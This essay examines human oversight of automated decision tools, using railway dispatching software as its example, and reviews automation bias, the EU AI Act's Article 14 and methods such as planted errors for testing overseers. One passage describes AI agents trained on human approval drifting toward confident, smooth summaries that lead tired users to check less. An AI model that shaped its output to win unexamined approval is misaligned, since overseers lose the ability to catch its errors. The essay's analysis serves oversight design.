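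An audit comes too late to help tonight's passengers and may take a long time to reveal a rare problem. Suppose the software makes 2,000 decisions a day, one of which strands passengers who needed a last bus, and auditors review 100 of them at random. They have a 5 per cent chance of seeing that day's case, so on average they take 20 days to find the first one. They would do better to review every decision that affects the last trains of the evening.

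A railway can use all three forms of oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend combining them and switching between them according to risk, complexity and the time available. Software could handle minor daytime conflicts under fixed rules, dispatchers could decide about last connections one by one, and a controller could write the plan for a blocked main line. Dispatchers would have to be able to see at all times which form is in use, because a dispatcher who thinks the software is waiting for her approval will not hurry to stop it.

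### The objection that oversight can legitimise bad systems

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms he examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 demand "meaningful" human involvement. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the promise of oversight makes poor algorithms look acceptable.

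The evidence for the first flaw comes largely from policing, courts and experiments. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically in harmful ways. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate automation bias.

Green illustrates the second flaw with a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to use a risk score when sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that may not change any decision has no use. He also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for precision, then defended it as only a second opinion when critics objected.

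A railway could fall into the same habit. A manager who is told that the software has no data on connections can answer that the dispatcher always has the final say. Even if that is true, passengers may still be stranded every week. Green would have the railway improve the software or stop using it. A column in The Straits Times adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it, presumably because people take precautions when they know nobody is checking.

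One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The business forecasts described earlier also suggest that people add something when they know a specific fact that the software lacks, as dispatchers often do.

Another reply is that engineers cannot add every relevant fact to the software in advance. Green would answer that people still cannot reliably combine such facts with an algorithm's advice, because they give too much weight to whatever it emphasises. Some of the pilots offered a poor route around a storm accepted it, which partly supports his view, but most did not.

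The third is that better design may help, and Green partly agrees. He considers cognitive forcing promising but doubts that design and training can remove the problem completely. He does not want to abandon human involvement or ban algorithms. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

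The demand for evidence is still justified after all three replies. A democratic vote on dispatching software may be excessive, but before a railway cites its dispatchers as a safeguard, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that they catch flawed plans, and an acceptance rate alone is not enough to show this.

### Does overseeing weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It concerns AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It is a position paper that draws together other people's research and proposes remedies, but reports no experiment of its own.

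The argument builds on Bainbridge's ironies of automation. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The user tires, approves more quickly and gets less practice at the underlying work, so she is less able to judge the next request.

Mitchell and colleagues identify a feedback loop that Bainbridge could not have described. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which encourage users to check even less. A railway could create the same loop by rewarding its software for every accepted recommendation. The loop would not affect a solver that minimises delay, but it might affect a language model that explains the solver's plans.

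They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions. They also argue that better displays will not solve the problem, because no display cures fatigue or gives a person expertise. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how quickly overseers' performance declines or whether professionals decline as much as casual users. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI for writing or programming, so "degrades" is a stronger word than the research on control rooms supports.

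Some of their remedies work even when the overseer is no longer alert. These include breaks, rotation between tasks, later audits, and a rule that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit when its output is approved. A railway that paid dispatchers a bonus for following recommendations would break that rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

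Article 14 therefore deals directly with information and the power to override. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not guarantee a workable alternative. Its treatment of automation bias is also limited, since the studies of training that Green cites suggest that a dispatcher can know about the bias and still accept a bad plan.

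The Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. An assistant for grid engineers is therefore covered only if it is a safety component, meaning roughly that its failure could endanger people or property. Software that switches lines by itself is more likely to fit that description than a tool that suggests options for the next day.

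Railways and air traffic control are not on the list. The EU regulates their safety mainly through separate railway and aviation laws, and lawmakers must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components under those laws. Article 14 therefore does not apply directly to a tool such as ADA-PMB just because it helps run a railway. Even under railway rules, the tool might not count as a safety component, since interlocking prevents most bad plans from causing anything worse than delay.

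The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Testing whether oversight is real

A railway can test whether a dispatcher's judgement is independent by changing the evidence while keeping the recommendation the same. In a simulator, she could handle the same conflict between two trains twice, some weeks apart and with different names. The software recommends sending the express first both times, but the last bus leaves on time in one version and waits in the other. If she holds the express only when the bus leaves on time, her decision depends on the evidence, but if she accepts the recommendation both times,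 it probably does not. This would distinguish a dispatcher who always agrees for good reasons from one who never checks the evidence. The test needs several pairs of scenarios, because someone who tossed a coin each time would produce the right pattern in a quarter of them.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a system's output and treating missed ones as a sign that an overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. On a live railway, someone would have to make sure that a plan containing a planted error could never reach the signal setter. A dispatcher would also have to catch 59 planted errors in a row before the railway could be 95 per cent confident that she misses fewer than 5 per cent of them. Pooling results across a control room makes it feasible to collect enough data but hides the weakest performers.

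A good result may also mean only that the planted errors were easy to spot. Two trains meeting on single track are easier to see on a graph than a missing bus. Test designers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and, as noted earlier, planting too many makes dispatchers unusually suspicious.

Reviewers can measure the quality of overrides without introducing artificial errors. They replay real cases, compare the dispatcher's plan with the software's, and estimate how often the overrides helped and by how much. But they also have to review acceptances. Operator A in the earlier example missed 2 flawed plans among 85 acceptances, and reviewers who checked only overrides would find neither. If they also checked a random fifth of the acceptances, they would find an average of only 0.4 missed plans, so they would need a much longer record to estimate how many flawed plans A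 misses.

Control rooms could also monitor behaviour continuously. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Review times might fall because of fatigue, or equally because of growing experience. Operators' own impressions can help interpret these data. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural measures with drivers' own sense of control over partially automated cars. Both kinds of measure are useful because a dispatcher who feels in control but misses most planted errors needs different help from one who catches them but feels powerless.

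Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If a railway required dispatchers to override 5 per cent of recommendations to prove their independence, and only 1 per cent were flawed, at least four in every five overrides would reject a sound plan.

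Tests of judgement also cannot show whether a good decision has any effect. To find out, the railway has to follow a sample of objections from the dispatcher's desk to the track and count how many reached the signal setter before the route was set. It should also check how managers treated dispatchers whose objections turned out to be wrong.
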